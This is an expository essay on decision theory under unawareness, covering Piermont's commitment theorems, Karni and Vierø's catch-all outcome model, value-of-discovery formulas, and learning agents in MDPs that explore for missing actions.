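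Piermont's September 2017 manuscript mistakenly describes Hal as unaware of z in s but already aware of it today in s′. Under that description, neither state contains a phone he hasn't heard of, so he has nothing to suspect, yet he still rejects every plan in s. This contradicts Theorem 3.6. The proof has a matching gap because it applies Theorem 3.4, which requires awareness of every option in the model, to an agent who is aware in each state only of what exists in that state.

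The slip is easy to repair. If Hal's awareness differed between the two states, he could tell them apart today by noticing whether he had heard of z. *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018) excludes such cases by assuming, as Halpern and Rêgo did, that an agent's awareness is the same in all the states she considers possible. Under this assumption, Hal hasn't heard of z today in either state, the example agrees with the theorem, and the proof works.

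By the theorem, a naively unaware agent never rejects every plan, because he thinks his list is complete. Rejecting every plan is therefore evidence that an agent suspects there are options he hasn't heard of. Accepting a plan is not evidence that he thinks he has heard of everything, because an introspectively unaware agent may well accept one too. For example, Hal will tell Avril to buy y if he suspects that z exists but is sure that he won't hear of it before the purchase, or that it would be no better than y.

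### Stating a price without hearing of new options

Anyone applying the theorem has to find out what Hal would accept without changing what he is aware of. Asking him to compare y with z would make him aware of z. Piermont's solution is to let Hal supply all the options himself. Hal writes a contingent plan and states the smallest payment for which he would commit to it. The experimenter then draws a number d from a known distribution. If d is at least Hal's stated price, he receives d dollars and must follow the plan. Otherwise, he remains free to choose at time 1. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised this kind of random draw in 1964.

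The draw gives Hal a reason to state his true price. Suppose he would need $30 to commit to a plan. If he says $50 and the draw is $40, he misses a deal he would have liked. If he says $10 and the draw is $20, he has to commit for $10 less than he needs. He also has a reason to submit his best plan. If another plan would need only $12, he gains $18 more from every draw above $30 by submitting that one. An agent with an acceptable plan, in the stricter sense, submits it with a price of zero.

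This procedure measures the least money Hal would accept to give up the later choice, whereas k is the most he would pay to keep it. The two amounts are equal if having slightly more or less money doesn't change how much he cares about the phone.

The procedure has the great advantage that the experimenter never needs to mention a phone or even know which phones exist. But it can still influence what a person has in mind. Piermont himself warns that any question about whether unforeseen objects exist may do this, and asking Hal how much he would need in return for giving up a later choice comes close to such a question. It might prompt a naively unaware person to wonder for the first time what he could be missing, and the experimenter would then record a suspicion that the experiment had caused.

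### Is "whatever I then think best" a plan?

The plan "buy whatever I then think best" can't count as a contingent plan, even though it mentions no phone Hal hasn't heard of and gives him exactly what waiting would give him. If it counted, every agent would find it acceptable, and Theorem 3.6 would never apply.

Piermont's definition excludes it, because c(φ) has to be a particular option. But a plan can still leave the judgement to one's later self, because its conditions can be any statements in his logic, including statements about preference. Hal may therefore write "if I then know that x is at least as good as y, buy x; otherwise buy y", which amounts to "buy whichever of x and y I then think best". When x and y are the only phones, this plan is acceptable whatever might change his mind, including events he can't foresee today.

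So the definition lets Hal postpone his judgement as long as he names the candidates now. He then gives up the right to buy anything not on his list, a right he would keep if he planned only to buy "whatever I then think best". This difference is a good reason to give the second kind of delay its own name. The theorems compare a list of everything Hal can name today with the same list left open to additions. Kreps's theory of menus could not make this comparison, because every menu in it is a list of named options.

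Some instructions fall between these. "Buy the phone that a certain magazine ranks first" names no phone, but it commits Hal to the top phone even if he dislikes it. Piermont's definition excludes this instruction too, although it is a real commitment and Avril could carry it out without consulting Hal. In Example 3, suppose that s and s′ are equally likely. Naming y is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.5, so k is 0.5. Suppose also that the magazine ranks y first when there is no z, and that when there is one, it ranks z first with probability 80% and x first otherwise. Following the magazine is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 × 2 = 1.3, which reduces k to 0.2. If the magazine always ranked z first when z was available, k would be zero.

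Halpern and Piermont show in *Partial Awareness* how useful such indirect references can be in contracts. Their buyer wants one kind of quantum computer and not another, but she is unaware of the technical properties that distinguish them and therefore can't mention those properties in a contract. She does know that one company's machines are exactly the kind she doesn't want, so she can refer to those machines instead and demand the right to return the computer if it turns out to be one of them.

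If we count such descriptions as plans, Theorem 3.6 remains true, since anyone who rejects every plan in the larger set also rejects every plan in the smaller one. But fewer introspectively unaware agents will reject every plan in the larger set. The claim that "any plan is available" to Hal therefore holds only for plans that name their options, and part of the k he reports may come from that restriction.

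Other authors keep a commitment in place but specify when the agent may reopen it. Mace, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, start from an "updateless" agent, which follows the plan that looked best from its original beliefs, whatever it later learns. They let this agent reassess the plan when it becomes aware of a new possibility, but it must do so using a revised version of its original beliefs. This agent is more constrained than someone who only waits, because ordinary news doesn't release it from the plan. In Piermont (2023), *Eliciting Awareness*, the revisions happen before any plan takes effect. A decision maker proposes a plan, an expert who is aware of more may reveal new contingencies, and the decision maker proposes again. When the expert has nothing new to reveal, the expert chooses which of the proposed plans to carry out.

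### Other reasons to refuse every plan

The theorems assume that writing a plan takes no effort. With ten independent yes-or-no facts to consider, a complete plan could need 1,024 conditions, and Hal might reasonably prefer to wait and see. The elicitation procedure doesn't remove this problem. In the earlier case, x and y are the only phones and the town may get a new network. Committing to x is worth 5 to Hal, and waiting is worth 9. He therefore needs a payment of 4 to commit to the short plan "buy x", but no payment to commit to the full plan. If d is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10, his expected gain from the draw is 1.8 with the short plan and 5 with the full one. If he would give up more than the difference of 3.2 to avoid the effort of writing the full plan, he will submit the short one with a price of 4. An observer who overlooked that effort would conclude that Hal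 suspects a missing phone, even though he knows them all.

Piermont later studied the writing of contracts directly in *Vague Preferences and Contracts*. The paper considers agents who must build contracts from statements in a language, some of which may be neither wholly true nor wholly false. Piermont finds that different restrictions on what agents can write may lead to different outcomes. The contracts an agent is willing to sign therefore depend on the means of writing them as well as on what she has in mind.

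Hal may also prefer delay because he couldn't prove a plan's conditions in court. The same worry could apply to any plan in Piermont's model, since every condition concerns what the agent will explicitly know. Piermont concedes that fear of an unenforceable contract has the same effect as introspective unawareness, and suggests that at a higher level the two are the same phenomenon, since both limit the contracts an agent can use. Treating them as one may be right for studying contracts, but it leaves two possible explanations for Hal's refusal, only one of which is that he suspects a missing phone.

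Mistakes in reasoning could also lead someone to reject her own plan because she fails to see that it covers every case, even if she is aware of every option. The 2017 model excludes such mistakes by assuming that agents implicitly know every logical consequence of what they know, but real people often reason badly about hypothetical cases. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, propose a way to detect this from bets. Suppose a bet wins if a share is worth more than $10. Someone who would pay to have it also win if the share is worth more than $20 has missed that any share worth more than $20 is also worth more than $10. Experimenters could test for such mistakes by offering her bets on the conditions she wrote in her plan.

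A simpler procedure would avoid most of these difficulties. Hal could write a list of phones, agree to choose from it at time 1, and state his price for giving up the right to go outside it. He wouldn't need to write any conditions, since he could leave the judgement to his later self. We could check that he kept the agreement by seeing which phone he bought. He would make the final choice himself whether or not he gave up that right, so a dislike of being bound by instructions would matter less. If he knew every phone, he could list them all and ask only for compensation for the trouble of writing a long list. A higher price would suggest he thinks there may be phones he can't name.

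### How much a refusal says about the price

A plan is unacceptable if there is any possibility, however remote, that the agent will come to know of something better. In the probabilistic version, Piermont lets her ignore possibilities with a probability of zero, but not ones that are merely very small. A refusal therefore says almost nothing about the size of k. In Example 3, let p be the probability Hal gives to z's existence and g the extra value he would get from z compared with y. If he waits, he gains g with probability p, so

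k = p × g

If z would be worth $100 more to him than y, he would pay $50 to wait when he gives z a probability of one half, and 10 cents when he gives it a probability of one in a thousand. In both cases, he finds every plan unacceptable. In practice, an observer cannot distinguish a price of 10 cents from carelessness or the effort of writing the plan, and so can draw conclusions only from a clearly larger price.

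The same point holds for a fully aware agent in the example with infinitely many states. If there is a limit to how much better one phone can be than another, Hal can bring k as close to zero as he likes by making his list long enough to cover the most likely states. Yet he finds no finite plan acceptable.

k also doesn't measure what the agent stands to lose by committing. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) retells the story of a governor in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people began to breed the snakes, many escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. In the paper's model, agents don't anticipate evidence that their beliefs can't explain. A governor like this would have asked for nothing extra to commit to the bounty, although keeping his options open would have been worth a great deal. The paper's other example is a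 tribe that performs a ritual every morning, believing that otherwise the sun won't rise. Since the sun always rises, the members never see anything that would make them doubt their picture of the world. If an agent's experience never surprises her, it gives her no reason to raise her k, however much she is missing.

Piermont (2021), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, proposes a rule for how strongly a surprise should affect an agent's beliefs. In his example, a patient may have disease A, B or C, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, which he had never heard of, and that tests have ruled out one of them. Under Piermont's rule, the patient first divides C's probability between the variants and then updates in the usual way. If he divides it equally, he ends up with 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. He could have divided it differently, but A must remain twice as likely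 as B, because the news isn't evidence against either. When the news rules out part of every possibility the agent had considered, however, the rule allows her remaining beliefs to change in almost any way. Piermont calls this a paradigm shift.

The 2017 theorems also place no limit on p or g. Piermont calls the strength of an agent's aversion to commitment "purely subjective", since she doesn't know what she is unaware of. Two people with the same list of phones and the same evidence can both reject every plan, one for 10 cents and the other for $50, and neither is mistaken under his model.

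## Putting a value on options one cannot name

In the example with the missing phone z, k was p × g, the probability that z exists times what it would add. We could calculate k because we knew what z was worth. Hal has never heard of z, so he has to put a number on something he can't describe. If he will pay $50 to wait but not $60, he behaves as though he has such a number. Economists disagree about what the number represents, and some of their models allow an agent to have none. Most of this work concerns unforeseen consequences of familiar options, and these consequences can affect waiting quite differently from unforeseen options.

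### A placeholder for unknown outcomes

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014; journal version 2017) starts with a list of actions and a list of known outcomes, then adds a catch-all outcome, N, for "none of the above". N may turn out to stand for one undiscovered outcome, many or none.

Their example has two medicines for the same complaint. Doctors have used one for years, while the other is newly approved and did better in tests. Either may succeed or fail, and either might have side effects that nobody has foreseen. A state assigns an outcome to each medicine, so with three outcomes, including N, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. Karni and Vierø call the four states without N fully describable. A patient might divide her probability among the nine like this:

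| | New medicine succeeds | New medicine fails | New medicine leads to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old medicine succeeds | 42% | 12% | 6% |
| Old medicine fails | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| Old medicine leads to N | 0% | 0% | 0% |

She expects no surprises from the old medicine because so many people have taken it. She gives the new one a 10% chance of producing an outcome she can't describe.

Karni and Vierø prove that if her preferences satisfy seven axioms, she values an action a by the formula

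V(a) = Σ π(s) u(a(s))

where π(s) is her probability for state s and a(s) is the outcome of the action in that state. This is ordinary expected utility with one extra number, u(N), the utility of the unknown. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the old medicine is worth 0.6 to her and the new one 0.7 + 0.1 × u(N). She will take the new one only if u(N) is above −1. If she dreads surprises and u(N) is −2, the new medicine is worth 0.5 and she stays with the old. In the model that Karni and Vierø had published in 2013, there was no N. If she kept the same relative probabilities for the four describable states, the new medicine's chance of success would be 0.7/0.9, or about 78%, and that model would predict the opposite choice.

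The theorem requires her to have preferences about N itself, but it isn't obvious what anyone could offer her. A bookmaker can promise to deliver whatever new outcome turns up, but can keep the promise only if one does. Karni and Vierø therefore allow an option to yield N only in states where somebody discovers something. They also assume that her ranking of N against known outcomes in those states doesn't depend on what she would get in the others. Without this assumption, u(N) could differ from one option to the next.

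We can infer both numbers from her choices. To learn how likely she thinks a discovery is, we can offer her two bets with the same prize. One pays if no unknown side effect appears, and the other pays with a stated probability, which we adjust until she doesn't mind which bet she holds. If that happens at 90%, she puts the chance of discovery at 10%. To learn her attitude to the unknown, we ask her to suppose that a new side effect has appeared. She can have the medicine fail, or she can take a gamble that gives her the new effect with probability ⅓ and success with probability ⅔. If u(N) is −2, the gamble is worth ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1 = 0, so she is indifferent. The first choice is easy to turn into a real bet, but the second is harder because no experimenter could deliver an unknown side effect on request.

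Both questions also mention undiscovered outcomes, so they might put the idea into her head, which Piermont took care to avoid. Karni and Vierø propose a check that doesn't mention them. They offer one bet that yields the good outcome if the old medicine works and the bad outcome if it doesn't, and a similar bet on the new medicine. For someone with only success and failure in mind, each bet has the same outcomes and odds as the medicine, so she should rank the bets as she ranks the medicines. Our patient would rather bet on the new medicine, which has a 70% chance of success compared with 60% for the old one, yet she takes the old one. The mismatch shows she has some further outcome in mind. It could be undiscovered, or it could be one she knows of but has neglected to list, as Karni and Vierø point out, since the same placeholder can stand for outcomes a person has forgotten to consider.

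The theory doesn't cover Hal's problem directly, because Karni and Vierø leave the discovery of new actions to later work. A new action changes the set of states more thoroughly than a new outcome does. Naming an unknown side effect gives four outcomes and 4 × 4 = 16 states, but leaves unchanged the four states that were already fully describable. If a third medicine appears instead, each of the original nine states splits into three, depending on what that medicine would do. An agent who suspects a missing option therefore can't treat even her fully describable states as complete.

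### Many periods and several unknowns

The 2017 theory allows for a single round of discovery. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends it to an agent who may discover new outcomes in every period. The number of possible histories then grows very fast. With two actions and one known outcome, there are 4 possible histories after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. If the agent could not discover anything new, there would be four branches in each period, giving 4, 16 and 64 histories.

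An agent can't plan for all of this in detail, and she knows that discoveries may change what she wants. She therefore uses a forecast of her later tastes. When Vierø applies the theory to someone who divides her wealth between consumption and an asset, the value of a plan is

V = u(c₀) + E[ Σ βᵗ u(ĉₜ) ]

where c₀ is what she consumes now, the sum runs over later periods, and ĉₜ is her present estimate of what she will consume in period t. One axiom lets her lump undiscovered outcomes together instead of imagining each possible discovery, for the purpose of "preventing the agent's head from exploding". When she does discover something, she may change course, but she still thinks her old plan was right given what she was aware of at the time. In Vierø's application, this makes asset prices fluctuate more than they would without discoveries.

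The agent in her model can change plans in every period, so the model does not explicitly assign a value to that freedom, but the value appears to be zero. The agent ranks complete contingent plans in advance and expects to follow the one she thinks best, so she has no evident reason to give anything up for the right to abandon it. The list of actions is also fixed, so the plan can cover everything she will ever be able to do.

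Both theories assign the same value to every unknown outcome, whichever action produces it. *Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) drops this assumption. People can look forward to surprises from one source and dread those from another. For example, some people feared unknown side effects of the COVID-19 vaccines, while drug companies hope for useful side effects, such as the one that led to sildenafil being sold as Viagra after clinical trials for another condition.

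In Vierø's version, a person deciding about a vaccine may have two unknown outcomes in mind, one good and one bad. Together with the two known outcomes, healthy and sick, these make four, so she distinguishes 4 × 4 = 16 states, while an observer can distinguish only nine. The observer can verify that something unforeseen has happened, but not whether she had expected it to be good or bad, or how she feels about it now. Vierø warns that her rational choices may look irrational to an observer who ignores such differences.

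A person is choosing between two actions, each worth 5 to her unless it leads to a surprise, which has a 10% chance in both cases. If she values surprises from the first at 10 and from the second at −10, the actions are worth 5.5 and 3.5 to her. If all surprises were modelled as having a single value u(N), both actions would be worth 4.5 + 0.1 × u(N), and an observer who knew her probabilities could not explain why she prefers the first. Vierø sets out conditions under which a person who values surprises differently depending on the action still behaves as if she maximised expected utility over the coarser states that others can verify.

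### Aversion, precaution and indecision

Some economists doubt that people average over the unknown in this way. Karni and Vierø compare their theory with one that Oliver Walker and Simon Dietz published in 2011. In the 2011 theory, agents know that they describe contingencies only coarsely. They don't have a single probability for everything, and they evaluate options much as people do in the "smooth" model of ambiguity, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005.

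In a model of that kind, an agent values an option under each view she takes seriously, applies a curved function to these values, and averages the results. Suppose an option is worth 16 or 4, depending on details she can't describe, and she gives the two equal weight. The plain average is 10. If the function is the square root, the average becomes (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the square root of 9, so the option is as good to her as a guaranteed 9. She would give up as much as 1 on average to avoid depending on those details. We can call this ignorance aversion. It differs from a low u(N) because it comes from the spread between the two values, so she would show it even if surprises were on average no worse than known outcomes.

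Disliking risk may also make awareness more valuable. Steele and Stefánsson cite a 2016 proof by John Quiggin that, within his framework, the expected value of gaining awareness rises with an agent's risk aversion.

Simon Grant and Quiggin gave the unknown an even larger role in 2015. They add "surprise states" and two unforeseen outcomes, one better than every known outcome and one worse. An agent first sorts her options by whether they might bring a favourable surprise, an unfavourable one or neither. She ranks every option in the favourable group above those without surprises, and those above every option in the unfavourable group. She weighs up the known outcomes only to compare options within the same group.

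This is a very strict form of precaution. A patient who thinks the new medicine might bring an unfavourable surprise takes the old one, however unlikely the surprise is. Under Karni and Vierø's formula, her choice depends on the probability of the surprise. If she gives N a 1% chance and raises the other probabilities in proportion, the new medicine is worth 0.77 + 0.01 × u(N), and she rejects it only if u(N) is below −17. At 10%, she rejected it if u(N) was below −1. Grant and Quiggin's rule makes sense for someone who can't estimate how likely a surprise is, which is how Karni and Vierø describe their agent. But nearly every action could go wrong in some unforeseen way, and if she puts them all in the unfavourable group, the rule doesn't help her choose between them.

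She may also be unable to rank the medicines at all. *Awareness of Unawareness Begets Indecisiveness* models people who can't compare some monetary payoffs because they might receive the money in states with unknown consequences, whose effect on their welfare they can't assess. For example, a bet might pay our patient $100 if the new medicine has an unknown side effect. If the effect is trivial, the money will be worth as much to her as it is today. If it stops her working, she may need the money badly, and if it leaves her unable to enjoy anything, the money may be almost useless.

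As in Evren and Ok's theorem, we can represent such preferences by a set of utility functions, where our patient prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. If she can say only that u(N) lies between −3 and 2, the new medicine is worth between 0.4 and 0.9, and she can't rank it against the old one, which is worth 0.6. If she can narrow the range to between −0.5 and 2, the new medicine is worth at least 0.65, and she prefers it. Incompleteness alone doesn't determine what she does while she is undecided. She may wait, take the old medicine out of habit or pick one at random. Even if she waits, she may not have judged waiting to be better.

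### How long to wait for a discovery

The cobra model of Halpern and colleagues has a version for introspectively unaware agents that comes closest to a direct theory of waiting. The agent has beliefs about what her actions cause, and she suspects that these beliefs may leave something out. If she knew which causal models she was missing, she could just give them a small probability. Since she doesn't, she uses two numbers instead. The discovery probability ξ(a) is her estimate of the chance that action a will reveal something she can't foresee. The value of discovery, v*, is her best guess at what such a discovery would be worth, including everything that would follow from it. She values an action by the formula

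V(a) = ξ(a) × v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × E[ payoff now + β × (value of her best action next period) ]

where she takes the expectation over the possibilities she does have in mind. After each action, she revises ξ in the light of what she has observed. (As printed, the formula revises ξ using what the true causal model would produce, which the agent doesn't know. We can read it as using what she expects to observe.) In the paper the list of actions is fixed, and she discovers that her beliefs about them were wrong. The formula works equally well if what she discovers is a new option.

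Suppose Hal can commit now to a phone worth 10, with no chance of a surprise. Waiting pays nothing in the current period, β is 0.9 and v* is 20. He starts with ξ at 0.2 and halves it each time he waits without discovering anything. Waiting is then worth

W(ξ) = 20ξ + (1 − ξ) × 0.9 × max(10, W(ξ/2))

We solve this from the end. At ξ = 0.05, waiting once more and then committing is worth 20 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 9 = 9.55, so he commits. Knowing this, we can work out the value of waiting at 0.1, and then at 0.2:

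| ξ | Value of committing | Value of waiting | Choice | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 11.27 | wait | 1.27 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10.10 | wait | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 9.55 | commit | 0 |

If he waits one period and finds nothing, the phone worth 10 is worth only 9 to him today. If he discovers something, he has 20 instead. Waiting one more period and then committing is therefore worth 9 + 11ξ, so he waits only while ξ is above 1/11, or about 0.091. Looking further ahead doesn't change this rule, because ξ can only fall while he finds nothing. By his own estimate, he has a 28% chance of discovering something in the two periods he is willing to wait.

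Discovery becomes less attractive as the best option he could commit to improves. If the best phone he knew were worth 19, he would wait only if ξ were above 0.66. If it were worth 5, he would wait until ξ fell to about 0.03. Halpern and colleagues also conclude that the unknown appeals to an agent whose known options are poor, and they note that this fits psychological findings from 2014.

The rule for revising ξ matters just as much. If ξ stayed at 0.1 however often Hal failed, waiting would always be worth more than 10 and he would never commit. This raises the questions of how an agent should estimate ξ from experience and whether her behaviour ever settles down.

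The timing of the reward matters too. In the formula, v* already includes any discounting. If a discovery instead gave Hal 20 in the next period, v* would be 18, the threshold would rise to 1/9 and he would commit at 0.1. If he can say only that v* lies between 15 and 25, he will wait at 0.2 and commit at 0.05, but at 0.1 he can't decide, because he should commit if v* is near 15 and wait if it is near 25.

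### Options can be refused, but consequences can't

Suppose what Hal might discover by waiting is equally likely to be worth 30 or −10. If it is a phone, he will buy it when it is worth 30 and otherwise buy the one worth 10. A discovery is then worth ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20, the figure we used above. If it is a consequence he has to accept, a discovery is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = 10. The threshold for ξ becomes 1/(10 − 9) = 1, so he never waits.

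People can usually ignore an option they don't like, so suspecting that an unknown option exists seldom gives them a reason to avoid finding it. Exceptions include the dieter who would rather not have cake on the menu. But an unknown consequence can be worse than anything a person has in mind, and its effect on their choice depends on which action might cause it.

A decision-maker has a reason for caution if committing to an option might lead to bad outcomes she cannot foresee. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, whose possible side effects are mostly unknown. A policymaker might reject the scheme even if she thinks it is better than doing nothing in every event she can describe. Suppose it is better by 5 in each of those events, and she gives a 10% chance to the catch-all, which covers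 everything she cannot describe. She will then refuse if she expects the scheme to be worse by more than 45 in the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson point out that she can be this cautious and still maximise expected utility.

If waiting might bring the unknown consequence, someone who fears that consequence has more reason to act now. Suppose a patient's treatment is worth 10 today, but she expects test results that would raise its value to 12 next period, which is worth 10.8 to her now, so she would ordinarily wait. If there is a 10% chance that her illness will develop in some unforeseen way in the meantime, and she values that at −20, waiting is worth only −2 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 7.72, and she will want treatment at once. Excitement can also lead people to act sooner, since someone with a high u(N) may take a new medicine partly to see what it does.

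The two kinds of unknown also differ in whether a contingent plan can cover them. The patient choosing between medicines can tell her doctor, "If I then know that the new medicine is worse than the old one, give me the old one; otherwise give me the new one." This covers side effects she can't describe today, just as Hal's plan for x and y covered changes of mind he couldn't foresee. She doesn't need to give anything up for delay, as long as the doctor can carry out the plan. But no plan will get her a third medicine she has never heard of. The part of k that remains when any plan is available therefore reflects unknown options, even for someone who worries mostly about unknown consequences. If she can't leave a plan, her k may reflect either kind of unknown.

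### Are the numbers arbitrary?

We can explain almost any amount of waiting by choosing v* and ξ to fit. With v* at 12, Hal commits at once, and with v* at 30, he also waits at 0.05. Halpern and colleagues base v* only on the agent's best guess, and they don't restrict how she revises ξ.

Steele and Stefánsson state the general objection that a model of unawareness may contain one free variable too many, because no choice seems able to reveal how a person feels about an outcome she is unaware of without making her aware of it. They admit that they have no fully satisfying direct answer, but they point to the work of Piermont and of Karni and Vierø as a partial one. They also describe their own method, which is to ask the policymaker which policy she prefers in each event she can describe, and which she prefers overall. If she prefers the scheme to doing nothing in every event she can describe,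 but prefers doing nothing overall, she must expect the scheme to do much worse than doing nothing in the events she can't describe.

This method fails if she suspects that some unknown property divides every event on her list, because she then has no fully described event to compare with the rest. An agent who suspects that she is missing an action is in a similar position, since that action would split every state.

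Even if we can measure the numbers, they may have no good basis. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that people can't properly evaluate experiences they have never had, and can go only by how much they value discovery itself. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people reason about vaguely described events all the time. Someone deciding whether to cycle to work may allow for "some unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. Similarly, a policymaker can judge the catch-all to be bad because unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been bad in the past. And someone going to an arts festival can hope to discover artists she has never heard of, because earlier festivals introduced her to some. This is a reasonable defence of a rough estimate, but it is weaker for an unprecedented technology, because people may disagree about which past cases resemble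 it.

Consistency also restricts the numbers a person can assign. Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle they call Awareness Reflection. If a person expects only to become more aware, her present probability for an event should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have afterwards. For example, she might give a 40% chance to sunshine tomorrow, 40% to cloud and 20% to some weather she hasn't thought of. If she were sure that her probability for sunshine would drop to 30% once she knew what the third kind of weather was, a bookmaker could make a certain 10 cents by selling her a bet that pays $1 if it's sunny for 40 cents now and buying it back later for 30 cents.

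Steele and Stefánsson defend a similar principle for preferences. If she prefers the beach today but predicts that she would prefer to stay home once she was more aware, she would pay to rule out staying home, and her k would be negative. They think this is irrational unless the new awareness would also transform her values. But these principles only constrain how her numbers relate to one another, so a person who gives discovery a 10% chance and another who gives it 1% can both satisfy them.

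A more radical criticism is that an unaware agent shouldn't be using expected utility at all. *A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness*, an essay on an online forum, argues that utilities have meaning only through the theorems that combine them with probabilities. If an unaware agent's beliefs are a set of probability distributions, those theorems don't apply to her. The essay then shows how hard it is to replace them, by proving that three plausible requirements conflict:

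- Her choice depends only on how likely each option makes each outcome, under every distribution in the set.
- If two options swap their consequences, she swaps the probabilities with which she chooses them.
- If she can choose between deciding in her usual way and deciding in some other way with different prospects, she keeps her usual way.

The proof uses an event that will happen after exactly one of her two choices, A or B, and she has no probabilities for which one. Swapping A and B leaves her with the same problem, so by the second requirement she chooses each half the time, and the event has a 50% chance in either case. Now she may hand the decision to someone who picks A 75% of the time. The event would then have a 75% chance if it depends on choosing A and a 25% chance if it depends on choosing B. By the third requirement she keeps the decision, so she chooses 50/50 over 75/25.

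Suppose a coin toss determines whether her choice counts. If her choice doesn't count, the event happens in the first case and not in the second. Deciding in her usual way now gives the event a 75% chance in the first case and a 25% chance in the second, while someone who always picked B would make it 50% in both. By the third requirement she again keeps the decision, but she now chooses 75/25 over 50/50. By the first requirement, she should have made the same choice both times.

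This result applies to agents who refuse to settle on a single probability distribution, so it does not show that v* or ξ is arbitrary. If such an agent gave each of the two cases a probability of one half, 75/25 and 50/50 would both amount to a 50% chance, and the conflict would disappear. So the proof shows a drawback of doing without such numbers, while the essay's first argument is that an unaware agent isn't entitled to them. But Karni and Vierø derive the numbers from preferences rather than assuming them. The assumption that matters most is their first axiom, which implies that the agent can compare any two options, including those that may lead to N. Someone who can't make these comparisons has no reason to accept the formula.

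In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) defends an argument that many of our comparisons fail in this way. He holds that we understand the long-run consequences of our actions too coarsely to compare them, so impartial concern for everyone's welfare can't guide our choices. One reply is that people who act on their best guesses will do better than people who refuse to compare. In *The Learning Trap*, Pandori (2026) simulated agents of both kinds because the debate had not moved beyond competing intuitions. A simulation can show which policy does better in a given environment, but its designer has to settle the disputed question of what the agents are missing.

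West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests a firmer basis for the numbers. In his model, a person knows the relevant facts but hasn't had time to work out everything they imply. He argues that we can then bound and estimate her unawareness, and use the estimate to decide how long she should keep thinking. This suits someone who could find the missing possibility by reflection. But Hal could think about x and y indefinitely without learning that z exists, so to estimate ξ he needs evidence about how often people who go looking for phones find one they hadn't heard of.

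## Learning agents that search for missing actions

Hal chooses a phone once. An agent that chooses repeatedly can spend some of its time looking for options it hasn't thought of, and computer scientists have worked out when such a search succeeds. They usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, and rewards. Whenever the agent acts, it receives a reward and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on its present state and its action. (A state here is a situation the agent can enter and leave, such as a position on a chessboard, rather than a complete way the world might turn out.)

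Most learning algorithms for MDPs assume that the agent knows which actions it can take and only has to learn what they do. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop this assumption. They regard unfamiliar states as a minor problem, since an agent that arrives in a new state can still try the actions it knows. They study introspectively unaware agents and set aside naively unaware ones, which would never look for a missing action. In one of their examples, a new video game player may know about the arrow keys but not that the game also responds to eye movements.

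One way to model the search is to add a special action called "explore" to every state. Exploring leaves the agent where it is, but may make it aware of another action it can take there. It can also have its own penalties and rewards. In chess, exploring means thinking, which uses up time but can be thrilling when it produces a good move.

The discovery probability D(j,t) is the chance that the agent finds a new action on its tth exploration of a state, given that j actions remain undiscovered there and the previous t − 1 explorations found nothing. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never falls as j rises, because finding something should be easier when there is more to find. How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so D rises. If an agent tests potential actions at random, D stays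 constant. Halpern and colleagues expect D to fall for a mathematician looking for a proof, because she will increasingly doubt that one exists. That reason doesn't quite fit the definition, since D(1,t) already assumes that there is something to find. But D(1,t) can still fall, because each failure is evidence that the proof, if it exists, is hard.

### Why the sum of D(1,t) matters

Suppose one action is missing. The chance that the agent still hasn't found it after T explorations is

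(1 − D(1,1)) × (1 − D(1,2)) × … × (1 − D(1,T))

If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1), this is ½ × ⅔ × … × T/(T+1), which equals 1/(T+1). If D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)², it equals (T+2)/(2(T+1)), which is always above ½.

| Explorations | Chance of still missing the action if D(1,t) = 1/(t+1) | Chance if D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

Whether D(1,t) is 1/(t+1) or 1/(t+1)², each exploration is less likely to succeed than the one before. But the sum of 1/(t+1) over all t is infinite, while the sum of 1/(t+1)² is about 0.64. Since 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the chance of still missing the action is at most e⁻ˢ, where S is the sum of D(1,t) so far. This chance falls to zero if the sum over all t is infinite. If that sum is finite and D(1,t) is always below 1, there is some chance that the agent will never find the action.

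The two formulas also correspond to different beliefs about the search. Suppose an agent is sure that its method can find the action, but considers every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After t − 1 failures, it will expect the next attempt to succeed with probability 1/(t+1). If it had started with a 50% suspicion that its method could never find the action, but otherwise had the same beliefs, that probability would be 1/(t+1)². An infinite sum therefore corresponds to an agent being sure that its method would eventually work.

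An agent learns to play near-optimally if, for any margin ε and any chance of failure δ, with probability at least 1 − δ its average reward eventually comes within ε of the best possible for an agent aware of every action. Halpern and colleagues prove that when D(1,t) is always below 1, an algorithm can guarantee this if the sum of D(1,t) is infinite. If the sum is finite, no algorithm can, even if the agent knows all the states, the number of actions and the highest reward. If there is only one state and j actions are missing from it, the impossibility result requires the sum of D(j,t) to be finite. For example, if an agent has one known action worth 10 and knows everything about the only other action, worth 20, except what it is, then with D(1,t) = 1/(t+1)² its expected average reward cannot exceed 15.

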